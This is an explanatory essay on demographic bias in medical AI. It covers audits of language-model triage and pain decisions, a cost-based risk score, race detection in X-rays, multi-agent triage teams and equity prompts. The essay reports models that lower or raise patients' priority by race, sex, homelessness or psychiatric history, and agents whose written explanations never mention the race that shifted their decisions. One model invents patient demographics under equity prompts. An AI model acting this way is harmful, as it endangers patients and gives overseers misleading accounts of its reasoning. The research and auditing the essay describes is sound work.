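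With 30 runs for each description, gaps as large as Claude's can't be due to chance. But they come from a single case, with symptoms that fit a disease closely linked to sex, so they don't indicate how a model treats women in general. An audit of thousands of varied complaints could include a few cases like this one and still report a small average difference.

### Psychiatric history, frequent visits and homelessness

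Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on children's triage, partly using 352 real visits. Qwen2.5-7B changed its triage level in 16.02% of comparisons, although the researchers had instructed it in the prompt to ignore most of the added details. After they trained it further on about 117,000 cases with levels assigned by nurses, the rate fell to 5.27%, the lowest of the ten. Nearly all of its remaining changes were by one level. Changes of more than one level were more common with some larger models and some medical models.

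Some of the added details, such as a recent hospital stay, can affect how urgent a case is, so counting how often the answer changes doesn't show which answer was better for the patient. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center addressed this by using patients whose later condition they knew.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) describes a study in which researchers took emergency records from two American hospitals, paired patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, and asked three open models which patient should go first. Only one patient in each pair later got worse, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Without extra details, the models picked that patient much more often than chance would predict.

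The team then added 18 kinds of detail, making 221,556 comparisons in total. When the patient who would get worse was described as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the model's choice moved away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history had the same effect in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews note that homelessness, substance use and age also caused harm, but race, language and insurance did not do so consistently.

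These findings are more serious than an unexplained flip, because the models gave lower priority to patients who needed care sooner. But the findings don't prove that the details are medically irrelevant. The researchers attached each detail to the patient who later got worse, so any detail that lowered priority would look harmful. If frequent visitors get worse less often than others who seem equally ill, a model that gave them lower priority could be right on average and still wrong about these patients.

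Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing wording. According to Alexander, the stigmatizing wording did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day is at greater risk of an overdose or a serious infection, which is a reason to see the patient sooner and makes a lower priority even harder to justify.

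### An audit of pain treatment

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether models repeat a well-documented human bias in pain treatment. Doctors in the United States treat pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in White patients. In some studies, women also receive less treatment than men. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid.

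The audit tested 17 models in 24 set-ups, some of which were the same model with step-by-step reasoning on or off. Each received six new cases, and most also received 50 cases from Q-Pain. Every case appeared with eight patient identities, four races for each sex, indicated by either a label or a name. Young and Matthews compared each of the other seven identities with the White man. In a trial run that included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models tested repeated that rating every time, which hid any bias, so the main experiments left it out.

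None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for all the tests in the study. Six were significant under a less strict correction applied within each set-up. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

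On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, which is strong evidence that any bias in pain ratings is small.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The audit could rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid, but a gap of five points in only 170. So it would usually have detected a gap as large as the 11 points between women and men in the emergency study, but could easily have missed one half that size. The expert's answer was to offer an opioid in every Q-Pain case used, and nine of the 17 set-ups tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time. Less clear-cut cases might reveal a bias that these cases couldn't.

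The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. A hospital would need to investigate this difference in prescribing even if every model treated all races alike.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | What changed in the case | What the model decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
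| Omar and colleagues | A background label | Urgency, tests, admission, mental health assessment | Small effects on urgency, large ones on mental health |
| Xiao and colleagues | A background story | Exam answer | Accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points in the newest version |
| Purkayastha and colleagues | A sentence with race, sex and age | Exam answer | 20.3% of answers changed |
| Young and Matthews, triage | Gender and first name | Triage level | Two of five models put women at less urgent levels more often |
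| UT Southwestern | One detail about the patient | Which of two patients goes first | Harm from psychiatric history and frequent visits, but not consistently from race |
| Young and Matthews, pain | Race and sex, by label or name | Pain rating and opioids | No difference after correction across the study |

Some of these results are compatible, given their precision. Omar and colleagues used 4,500 answers per group for each question and found that race changed urgency by less than two percentage points. The pain audit had only 50 Q-Pain cases and often couldn't rule out a five-point gap in opioid decisions. If race had the same small effect on opioids as on urgency, the pain audit would probably have missed it.

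The studies also used different measures. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than running the same prompt again, with a median difference of half a percentage point. Purkayastha and colleagues reported a rate of 20.3% without subtracting a comparable baseline. Their result and the pain audit's null result could therefore come from models that are equally sensitive to race.

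The studies conflict on homelessness. Omar and colleagues found that it made models more likely to rate a patient urgent and recommend admission, whereas Jarrett's team found that it could lead a model to rank a sicker homeless patient behind a less sick one. The form of the question may explain the difference, because a model that assesses one patient at a time can rate everyone urgent, but one that chooses between two patients has to put one second. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking both questions about the same homeless patients, and the two studies also used different models and cases.

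Whether a swap test detects an effect can depend on the case. A broken thighbone is clearly painful, and in the first part of the pain audit, differences between cases accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in pain ratings. The diagnosis is less clear for a headache with blurred vision, so the patient's sex can influence it more. Audits meant to find bias should therefore include borderline cases, but estimating how often bias affects patients requires a realistic mix.

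Newer models aren't consistently fairer. In the original Q-Pain study, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently by race and sex, though a later retest cast doubt on the GPT-2 result. The newer models in the pain audit mostly didn't show such differences. One exception was Beam, an open model released in October 2026, which rated Black women's pain higher than White men's, but by only 0.17 points on the ten-point scale. However, the largest gap between men and women in any of these audits came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than the models that Omar and colleagues tested. The proprietary models in the pain audit were smaller or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of these audits covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

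### Findings that recur

When adding a race label has clearly changed urgency or treatment, it has often led to more care for Black patients. The Mount Sinai study found this for urgency, and the six differences in the pain audit followed the same pattern. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that in 57 of 60 runs, teams of models rated the man with chest pain as more urgent when the case called him Black. The physicians who watched Schulman and colleagues' filmed actors tended to recommend less care for Black patients.

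Black patients may still receive worse care. FairMedQA's stories about race lowered accuracy for Black patients. A test that varies only race can also miss a problem affecting one sex. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between men and women depended on the patient's race.

Details about a patient's social situation or psychiatric history had stronger effects than race in several studies. Omar's group and the gastroenterology audit found this for mental health assessments, and Jarrett's team found it for priority in the queue. *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing* (Omar, Naffaa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine changes to referral notes in 30 cases. A dismissive remark from the referring doctor made the models treat patients as less urgent, while race, income and a language barrier had no detectable effect.

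A model's size and medical training don't reliably predict its fairness. Omar and colleagues found biases in both large and small models, and Aljohani and colleagues found that neither larger size nor medical training consistently made triage more stable. In the exam audit by Purkayastha and colleagues, MedGemma 27B changed its answers least often and OpenBioLLM most often, though both were built for medicine. A hospital therefore needs to test the model it plans to use, with the prompts and kinds of patients it expects, rather than rely on an audit of a similar model.

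## Why removing demographics from the input is not enough

A triage model can serve Black patients worse even when race is deleted from its input, because it may rely on past bills, X-rays and recorded oxygen levels, which can also carry traces of race. A swap test would not detect this, because it checks only whether the demographic label changes the answer. If a hospital deleted race, sex and income from every case, a model that had failed the test would pass, since both copies of each vignette would be identical. Any remaining changes in its answers would be ordinary instability.

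### A program that never received race

The best-documented example is an American algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. It predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of data on age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and it specifically excluded race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which used the scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

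A swap test would have found nothing, because there was no race field to change. The score also predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Yet Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

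Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and distrust of doctors. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, and the program correctly predicts costs of $12,000 for the White patient and $10,200 for the Black patient. If help goes to anyone with predicted costs above $11,000, only the White patient gets it.

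Adding race to the inputs would probably have changed the scores little. Patients with the same score had about the same costs regardless of race, so the bills and diagnoses already contained most of the information about costs that race could have added.

Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program could not achieve that much, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the coming year, which nobody knows in advance.

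### Changing what the program predicts

The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models without race as an input. The models differed only in what they predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the 3% rated riskiest | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
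| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group, even though no model received race as an input. Models that predicted illness forecast spending less accurately, which matters to an insurer but not to a sick patient.

The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million people. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the program's prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

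Doctors made the final decision about most patients but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

If cost is the only outcome available, deleting the right inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that, under certain conditions, a developer should drop an input that is associated with the proxy (such as cost) and the true outcome in opposite directions once the other inputs are known. In their test on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, a model without past costs or demographics found more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than a model with all the inputs. Because they dropped both kinds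 of input together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing demographics.

A developer also needs some measure of real illness to discover that cost is a bad target, though this may not take many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased target using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

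### Race in an X-ray

Even if a hospital deletes the race field from a patient's record, an AI system can still infer race from an X-ray. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to predict the race that patients reported. On X-rays, the classifiers scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

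The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body mass index alone scored 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The classifiers still did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't recognize them as X-rays. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Gichoya and colleagues never found the feature responsible, and they suspect that nobody can make these images "colorblind".

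Other kinds of scan may contain less information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that AI predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds but predicted race less accurately, and that the race predictions didn't carry over well to other institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on other facts that differ between racial groups. But for chest X-rays, *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) reports that demographic information remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so disease can't fully explain why it is detectable.

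A classifier may contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test for new disparities in diagnosis. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have less direct evidence for models using this information than for models containing it.

### Shortcuts that fail at the next hospital

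If a classifier uses demographic information, it may be taking a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose 30% of a hospital's older patients and 5% of its younger ones have an enlarged heart. A certain appearance on the X-ray is five times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. When an X-ray has that appearance, the probability of an enlarged heart is 68% for an older patient and 21% for a younger one. A classifier that flags any probability above 50% will flag only the older patient.

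At a second hospital, 20% of each group has the condition, so the correct probability is 56% for both patients. A classifier that still relies on the first hospital's rates, which supported sound inferences there, will miss the condition in the younger patient.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. To measure how much a model had learned about age, sex or race, they froze its internal features and trained a simple program to guess the attribute from them. Models whose features revealed more about age tended to have larger gaps between age groups in how often they wrongly classified sick patients as healthy (a correlation of 0.82). This is consistent with the models using shortcuts, though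 a correlation can't prove it.

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcuts. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features, and adjusts the disease model until those predictions fail. On the Boston data, such methods closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the fairer models did worse on some other measures. In detecting whether an X-ray was normal, for example, they had lower precision, and the reliability of their probabilities differed more between groups.

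Fairness in Boston often didn't predict fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained on Stanford data wrongly labeled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. On the Boston data, it made this mistake 3.2 percentage points more often for women.

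Removing demographic information still helped on average. Across 42 tests on outside data, the models whose features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps between groups than the models that had looked fairest on data from their training source. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) also reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Reducing a model's reliance on race can therefore be worthwhile, even if Gichoya and colleagues are right that nobody can remove it from an image completely.

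Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading model that learns from X-rays and text together. The model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. But *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) found little bias of this kind in a program that reads pathology reports. Removing the features that the program shared with a race predictor changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points.

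### When the measurement is wrong

Sometimes the error is in the measurement, before any software runs. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high in people with dark skin.

Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 89%, but a pulse oximeter shows 90% for the one with light skin and 93% for the one with dark skin. A triage program that raises the urgency below 92% will do so only for the patient with light skin. Deleting race from the record doesn't correct the reading. It may not even hide race, since *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski et al., 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

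A swap test can penalize the better program. If both versions of a vignette give a pulse oximeter reading of 93%, a program must give the same answer to both to pass, but that reading is less reassuring in a patient with dark skin. A program that asked for a blood sample sooner for that patient would give safer advice and fail the test. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so a more accurate oximeter would be a better remedy than relying on race. Until hospitals have one, removing every sign of skin tone from the input also removes the only warning that the reading may be wrong.

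### Teams of language models

With language models, developers can at least find and delete the words that state a patient's race. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Disparity Laundering* that the timing of this deletion matters. They tested teams of models, which developers build in the hope that several agents will correct one another's mistakes.

Each team consisted of five copies of one model: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama. The agents triaged 120 real emergency cases, with each patient labelled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or given no race. They first answered separately, then revised their answers in two rounds after reading other agents' decisions, and passed the results to a final step that acted as the attending physician. The four team structures differed in whose decisions each agent read. In a shared pool, each agent read those of all the others. In a ring, it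 read those of its two neighbours, and in a chain, only those of the agent before it. In a hub, one agent read the decisions of the other four, which read only that agent's.

All 20 combinations of model and structure gave the Black version more urgent triage on average. The researchers ran each combination three times. The Black version got more urgent triage on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no gap in the other three. The gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 triage levels. If every difference was one level, the largest gap means about seven more patients in 100 got the more urgent level when labelled Black than when labelled White. No structure was safest for every model.

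Teamwork didn't help because the agents shared the bias. If each agent's answer is the right level plus a common bias plus its own random error, averaging five answers shrinks the random errors but not the bias. Discussion can even strengthen the bias, as in the case of a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. For the White version, all five agents chose level 3 at the start and at the end. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, and after one round of discussion those two switched to level 2.

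Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the final step. In one test, they told it to base its decision strictly on the clinical presentation. In another, they removed any mention of race from the case it received. Neither change moved the gaps by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps grew. In the example of the man with the fever, the last step receives five votes for level 2 in the Black version and five votes for level 3 in the White version, so removing race at that step does not remove its effect on the votes.

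Warning every agent about stereotypes from the start was worse, widening the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. Talk of racial disparities may have made the models lean further towards the group they associate with poor care, but the experiment didn't test this.

The agents' explanations did not reveal the problem either. In a further experiment with two of the models, the final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations the agents wrote in those cases mentioned race.

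### Pooling several versions of a patient

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose giving each of five agents a different version of the patient's case. One version each describes him as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and the fifth omits his race. The final step also receives the case without his race. In the shared pool, the gap between the agents reading the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in an ordinary team's final decisions. In the chain, where the agents never pool their views, the gap grew for three of the five models.

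Those percentages measure different things. An ordinary team's gap is between its decisions about two versions of a patient, while the mixed team's gap is between two of its members. The mixed team's final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the team reads the same five versions whatever the patient's actual race. Giving all five agents the case without a race also prevents this dependence, and it left accuracy about the same. The simplest remedy for a demographic label in text is therefore to delete it before the first agent reads the case.

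Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixed team could still help when proxies remain after the label is removed, but they didn't test this. It would require changing more than the label, because a name or dialect in the note that suggests the patient is Black will appear in all five versions unless someone varies it too.

Equal answers can also be wrong. In the 60 cases where the hospital recorded a triage level, the teams were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, usually by rating patients as less urgent than the hospital had.

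### Prompts that bring demographics back

A model can introduce demographics into its answer even when the question contains none. Guidance on clinical AI increasingly recommends telling models to reason with attention to diversity, equity and inclusion. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added a one-sentence instruction of this kind to medical questions and collected 376,000 answers from 47 models, including answers to control prompts. The share of answers that introduced a demographic attribute not in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. It rose in every model, and far more than after a neutral sentence of similar length.

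Most of these additions were harmless. About 91% were general statements about populations, such as which groups have a disease more often, and some of these were to be expected because the prompts named racial minorities. But in 0.71% of all answers to the equity prompts, the model made up an attribute for the patient.

The additions changed the chosen option in 2.4% of answers, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in her neck and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed her correctly until the prompt included an instruction to account for disparities. The model then discussed disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and chose the wrong thyroid disease, although the question didn't give her race.

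Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. It should have fallen by about 2.4 points if all of the changed answers would otherwise have been right, so Mardian and Liu may overstate the harm, or the prompt may have improved other answers. Depending on the prompt's wording, additions appeared in 14% to 56% of answers. A developer who adds an equity instruction should therefore test its exact wording on cases that state no demographics.

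### What removal costs when the attribute is relevant

Deleting every demographic attribute also deletes the medically relevant ones. Suppose equal numbers of men and women arrive with the same lower abdominal pain, and 4% of the women have a pregnancy outside the uterus. A program that doesn't know the patient's sex can only estimate the risk at 2% for everyone. If doctors order a pregnancy test when the risk is above 3%, the program will recommend the test for nobody, and if they order one above 1%, it will recommend the test for everyone, including the men.

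Yang, Zhang and colleagues make the same point about images. Sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so they think a model should use sex in proportion to its true effect rather than ignore it. For text, a hospital could sometimes replace the attribute with the relevant fact, such as recording whether the patient could be pregnant instead of the patient's sex. It could also give housing status to the program that plans the discharge but not to the one that sets the triage level.

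A hospital can withhold an attribute from a model and still record it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find racial bias in a program that didn't use race only because the hospital had asked patients their race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in collections of medical images so that researchers can check for such bias.

### What a swap test can certify

Passing a swap test is evidence that a particular system, with a particular prompt, gives nearly the same answers to the tested cases when one stated label changes. "Nearly" depends on the smallest effect the test could detect. The tested system has to be the whole one, since testing a single agent doesn't reveal how much a team will shrink or enlarge its bias. Other failures need other checks:

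| Possible failure | Check that could find it |
|---|---|
| The program predicts the wrong outcome, such as cost | Compare how ill patients with the same score are in each group |
| An image model uses a demographic shortcut | Compare missed diagnoses between groups at every hospital that uses it |
| A device errs more for some patients | Compare its readings with a more reliable measurement |
| A prompt makes the model invent demographics | Read its answers to cases that state none |

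Checks based on outcomes can conflict. At the first hospital in the enlarged-heart example, the classifier's estimates of 68% and 21% were both correct, yet it missed every younger patient with the condition whose X-ray had that appearance. Lowering the cut-off to 20% for younger patients would catch them, but 79% of the newly flagged patients would be healthy. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect test generally can't have both equally reliable probabilities and equal error rates in the two groups. A swap test can't determine which matters more for the disease in question, so the hospital has to decide.

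## Why an unjustified change counts as unfair treatment

A hospital that runs all these checks will probably find some differences that no medical fact explains. Premise 5 of the argument is that every such difference treats someone unfairly. This premise is hard to apply to software because philosophers have mostly written about discrimination by people, who have attitudes and intentions that a triage program lacks. The word "every" is also doubtful, because it includes differences that harm nobody, help patients who usually get worse care, or happen by chance.

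### Four accounts of wrongful discrimination

Suppose the program puts the man with chest pain at level 3 instead of level 2 because the note describes him as Black, and he waits an extra 40 minutes. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for a person, for example by giving her interests too little weight. Indifference can be disrespectful even without hatred. On this view, the wrong done to the man would lie in how someone made the decision.

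A program can't be disrespectful in this sense because it doesn't weigh anyone's interests, but the people who use it can be. If a hospital's managers learn from an audit that the program makes Black patients wait longer, and keep it because replacing it would be a nuisance, they give those patients' safety too little weight. The same 40-minute delay might have involved no disrespect a year earlier, when nobody had reason to suspect the program.

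In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it expresses a view of them as having lower moral worth and comes from someone with power over them. She contrasts seating school pupils by surname with seating them by race. Both traits are irrelevant to seating, but only seating by race recalls a history of treating one group as inferior.

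Hellman's account doesn't require a bad intention, and hospitals clearly have power over patients. But it is harder to apply when nobody can see the effect. Neither the man in the waiting room nor the nurse knows that the word "Black" added 40 minutes to his wait. Hellman could still call the delay demeaning, because she holds that an act's meaning depends on its best interpretation in its social context, not on whether anyone notices. A clearer example is a model that recommends a mental health assessment for a man with a strained back because he is gay. The patient can see that recommendation, and it implies that being gay is a symptom.

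Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account is the easiest to apply to software. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), he argues that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that a harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. On this account, it doesn't matter that a program has no intentions, because 40 minutes of untreated chest pain are equally dangerous whatever caused the delay. He also limits group discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning those that affect how people treat one another in many areas of life, such as racial groups but not people whose surnames start with M.

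Sophia Moreau, in *What Is Discrimination?* (2010), argues that people are entitled to certain freedoms to decide how to live without having to count traits such as skin colour as a disadvantage. A patient who has heard that chatbots treat homeless people differently has to decide whether to mention that she sleeps in her car, even if that fact could help a doctor. She has lost some freedom to speak openly about her health. This explanation doesn't fit a patient who suspects nothing, but Moreau's later book, *Faces of Inequality* (2020), adds that discrimination can also wrong people by helping to keep their group subordinate, or by denying them a basic good that they need to be equal members of society, which plausibly includes emergency care.

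The 40-minute delay can count as wrong under all four accounts, although under Eidelson's it does so only if somebody was careless or indifferent. The accounts differ more on unusual cases and on whom to blame.

### The program, the developer and the hospital

Blaming the program would be pointless, because it can't understand a complaint or owe anyone an apology. Blaming the nurse who follows its advice rarely makes more sense, because she sees only one version of each patient, and a single decision at level 3 may look reasonable.

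If a hospital triaged 25,000 women a year using a program with a bias as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's, about 1,100 more of them would be put at a less urgent level than if they had been men. No nurse could notice this from her own shifts, because detecting it requires testing thousands of cases. The developer could run those tests before selling the program, and the hospital could run them before using it.

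Developers and hospitals can therefore both be responsible, for different failures. A developer chooses the training data and the outcome that the program predicts, as the makers of the cost-based program did. A hospital decides where to use the program, which patient details to send it and how much staff should rely on its advice. If both tested the program properly with the methods available and the bias was too small to detect, perhaps neither deserves blame. The affected patients are still entitled to have the bias fixed once someone finds it.

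### A change that harms nobody

At four in the morning, with two doctors free, levels 2 and 3 may lead to the same care. If the program assigns the man the less urgent level because he is Black, but a doctor sees him at once anyway, then on Lippert-Rasmussen's account he is not harmed and so not wronged. Using the program can still be wrong on this account because it exposes Black patients as a group to a higher risk, since the same effect will cause delays on a busy evening.

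Some changes involve no medical risk. Suppose a chatbot gives every patient the correct advice, and all recover equally well, but it explains the advice to Black patients in much simpler words without any evidence that they need this. On Hellman's account, this could still be wrong because talking down to people on the basis of race is a familiar way of treating them as inferior. A defender of the harm account could count the insult as a harm, but only if the patient noticed it, and most patients never see how the chatbot answers anyone else.

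Many differences in wording are not wrong on any of these accounts. For example, nobody has reason to object if a model writes "soon" for one patient and "promptly" for another. If an auditor counted every change in the text as unfair, the serious cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones. Premise 5 is more plausible if it covers only changes that affect a patient's care, expose the patient to a risk, or treat the patient as inferior.

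### A change that moves other patients back

The teams of language models that Wang and colleagues tested consistently gave the Black version of a case slightly more urgent triage. More urgent triage moves a patient up the queue and makes others wait longer, so the change can harm other patients even if it seems welcome because doctors have often given Black patients less care. Suppose each patient takes 15 minutes and the program moves a Black patient from sixth place to third because of his race. He is seen 45 minutes sooner, and three other people each wait 15 minutes longer.

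The four accounts lead to different conclusions here. Hellman would probably not call the change demeaning to White patients, because putting them second doesn't recall a history of treating them as inferior. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, the change could be an improvement if the patient who gained was worse off than the three who lost, since the total waiting time is the same. But being seriously ill also counts as being badly off. If one of the three has a ruptured appendix, waiting 15 minutes longer may matter more to her than waiting 45 minutes less matters to the patient who gained. On Eidelson's account, managers who knew about the effect and kept it would need to show that they had given everyone's interests proper weight.

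An accidental bias in the program is a poor way to correct for bias elsewhere, even if the two cancel out on average. Suppose staff tend to put Black patients 0.05 levels too low and the program puts them 0.05 levels too high, so that the final decisions are right on average. This could justify a deliberate correction if someone had measured the staff's bias and checked the combined result. But an accidental bias might be large in the department where staff are fair and absent in the one where they aren't. It also helps a wealthy Black patient at the expense of a homeless White one. The patients who move back therefore have a legitimate complaint, though a less serious one than a patient whom both staff and software put too low.

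### Extra tests as a burden

In the study by Omar and colleagues, several models recommended more testing for high-income patients. This favours those patients if the extra tests are useful, but a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and any test can raise a false alarm.

Suppose 1,000 rich patients are scanned for a disease that 1% of them have, and similar poorer patients are not. The scan finds nine of the ten cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients, which is about 50 people. If early treatment saves lives and the follow-up is a blood test, the poorer patients are missing out. If the disease grows slowly and the follow-up is surgery, they are better off without the scan. The flip rate and the direction of the flips are the same in both cases, so they can't show which group is treated worse.

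The accuracy argument can show that someone got the wrong answer, but not who. The patient harmed may be the one who received more care, so an auditor who assumes that more testing is always better will sometimes report the harmed group as the favoured one. The audit therefore needs a clinical standard for how much testing the case requires. A patient has grounds for complaint if the program moved their care away from that standard.

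Extra care can also be wrong because of what it implies about the patient. An unneeded mental health assessment might take 20 minutes and do no lasting damage, so it is a small matter under the harm account. Under Hellman's account, it is more serious if the only reason for it is that the patient is transgender.

### Random changes and arbitrary decisions

Some changes in a model's answer have nothing to do with demographics. Given the same prompt twice, a model might put a woman with chest pain at level 2 the first time and level 3 the second. If level 2 is correct, the second answer is bad for her, but it isn't obviously unfair.

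In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) examine the complaint that an algorithm's decision is arbitrary, mainly in hiring and lending, where employers and lenders choose their own criteria. "Arbitrary" could mean unpredictable, unconstrained by any rule, or unreasonable. They think "unreasonable" fits the complaint best, and then ask whose interests a reasonable decision has to serve. A lender might owe the public or the borrower a good reason, but someone would have to show that this duty exists. Without such a duty, a decision is arbitrary when it fails to serve the lender's own aims.

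Creel and Hellman conclude that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but job applicants have no general right to a sensible employer. Creel and Hellman allow exceptions where people have some other right, as in criminal justice. If a decision-maker has a duty to serve someone's interests, the wrong is breaking that duty, and the arbitrariness itself doesn't matter.

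Medicine usually falls under that exception. Doctors owe their patients competent care, so a random error in triage can wrong the woman even if the program treats all groups alike. She is objecting to unreliable care, and her complaint would be just as strong if every other patient had received the same wrong answer. She doesn't have this complaint if both triage levels are medically acceptable. The Black man who lost 40 minutes because of his race can also object to unreliable care, and he can add that the hospital imposed the risk on him because of his race. The theories of discrimination explain this additional complaint.

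The difference also matters when many hospitals use the same program. Creel and Hellman worry mainly that one system used across a whole sector can shut the same person out everywhere. They note that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener for job candidates. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong at random. A patient who asks at three hospitals has a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting three wrong answers. If the model is instead always wrong about the same 10% of patients, those patients get the wrong answer at all three.

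Making a model perfectly repeatable can therefore make its mistakes harder to escape. Creel and Hellman recommend making decisions less uniform, including by adding randomness. Randomness suits hiring, where several candidates may deserve the job, better than medicine, where it makes a correct diagnosis worse. A second opinion from a different model or a doctor would serve the patient better.

It can be hard to tell whether a stable error is group discrimination. Some models change their answer after a harmless rewording. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, this would be a fault in the model rather than group discrimination, because people who prefer one synonym to another are not a socially salient group. But if a model gives worse answers to patients who write in a certain dialect, the wording is a proxy for race or class, and its effect needs the same scrutiny as the effect of a racial label.

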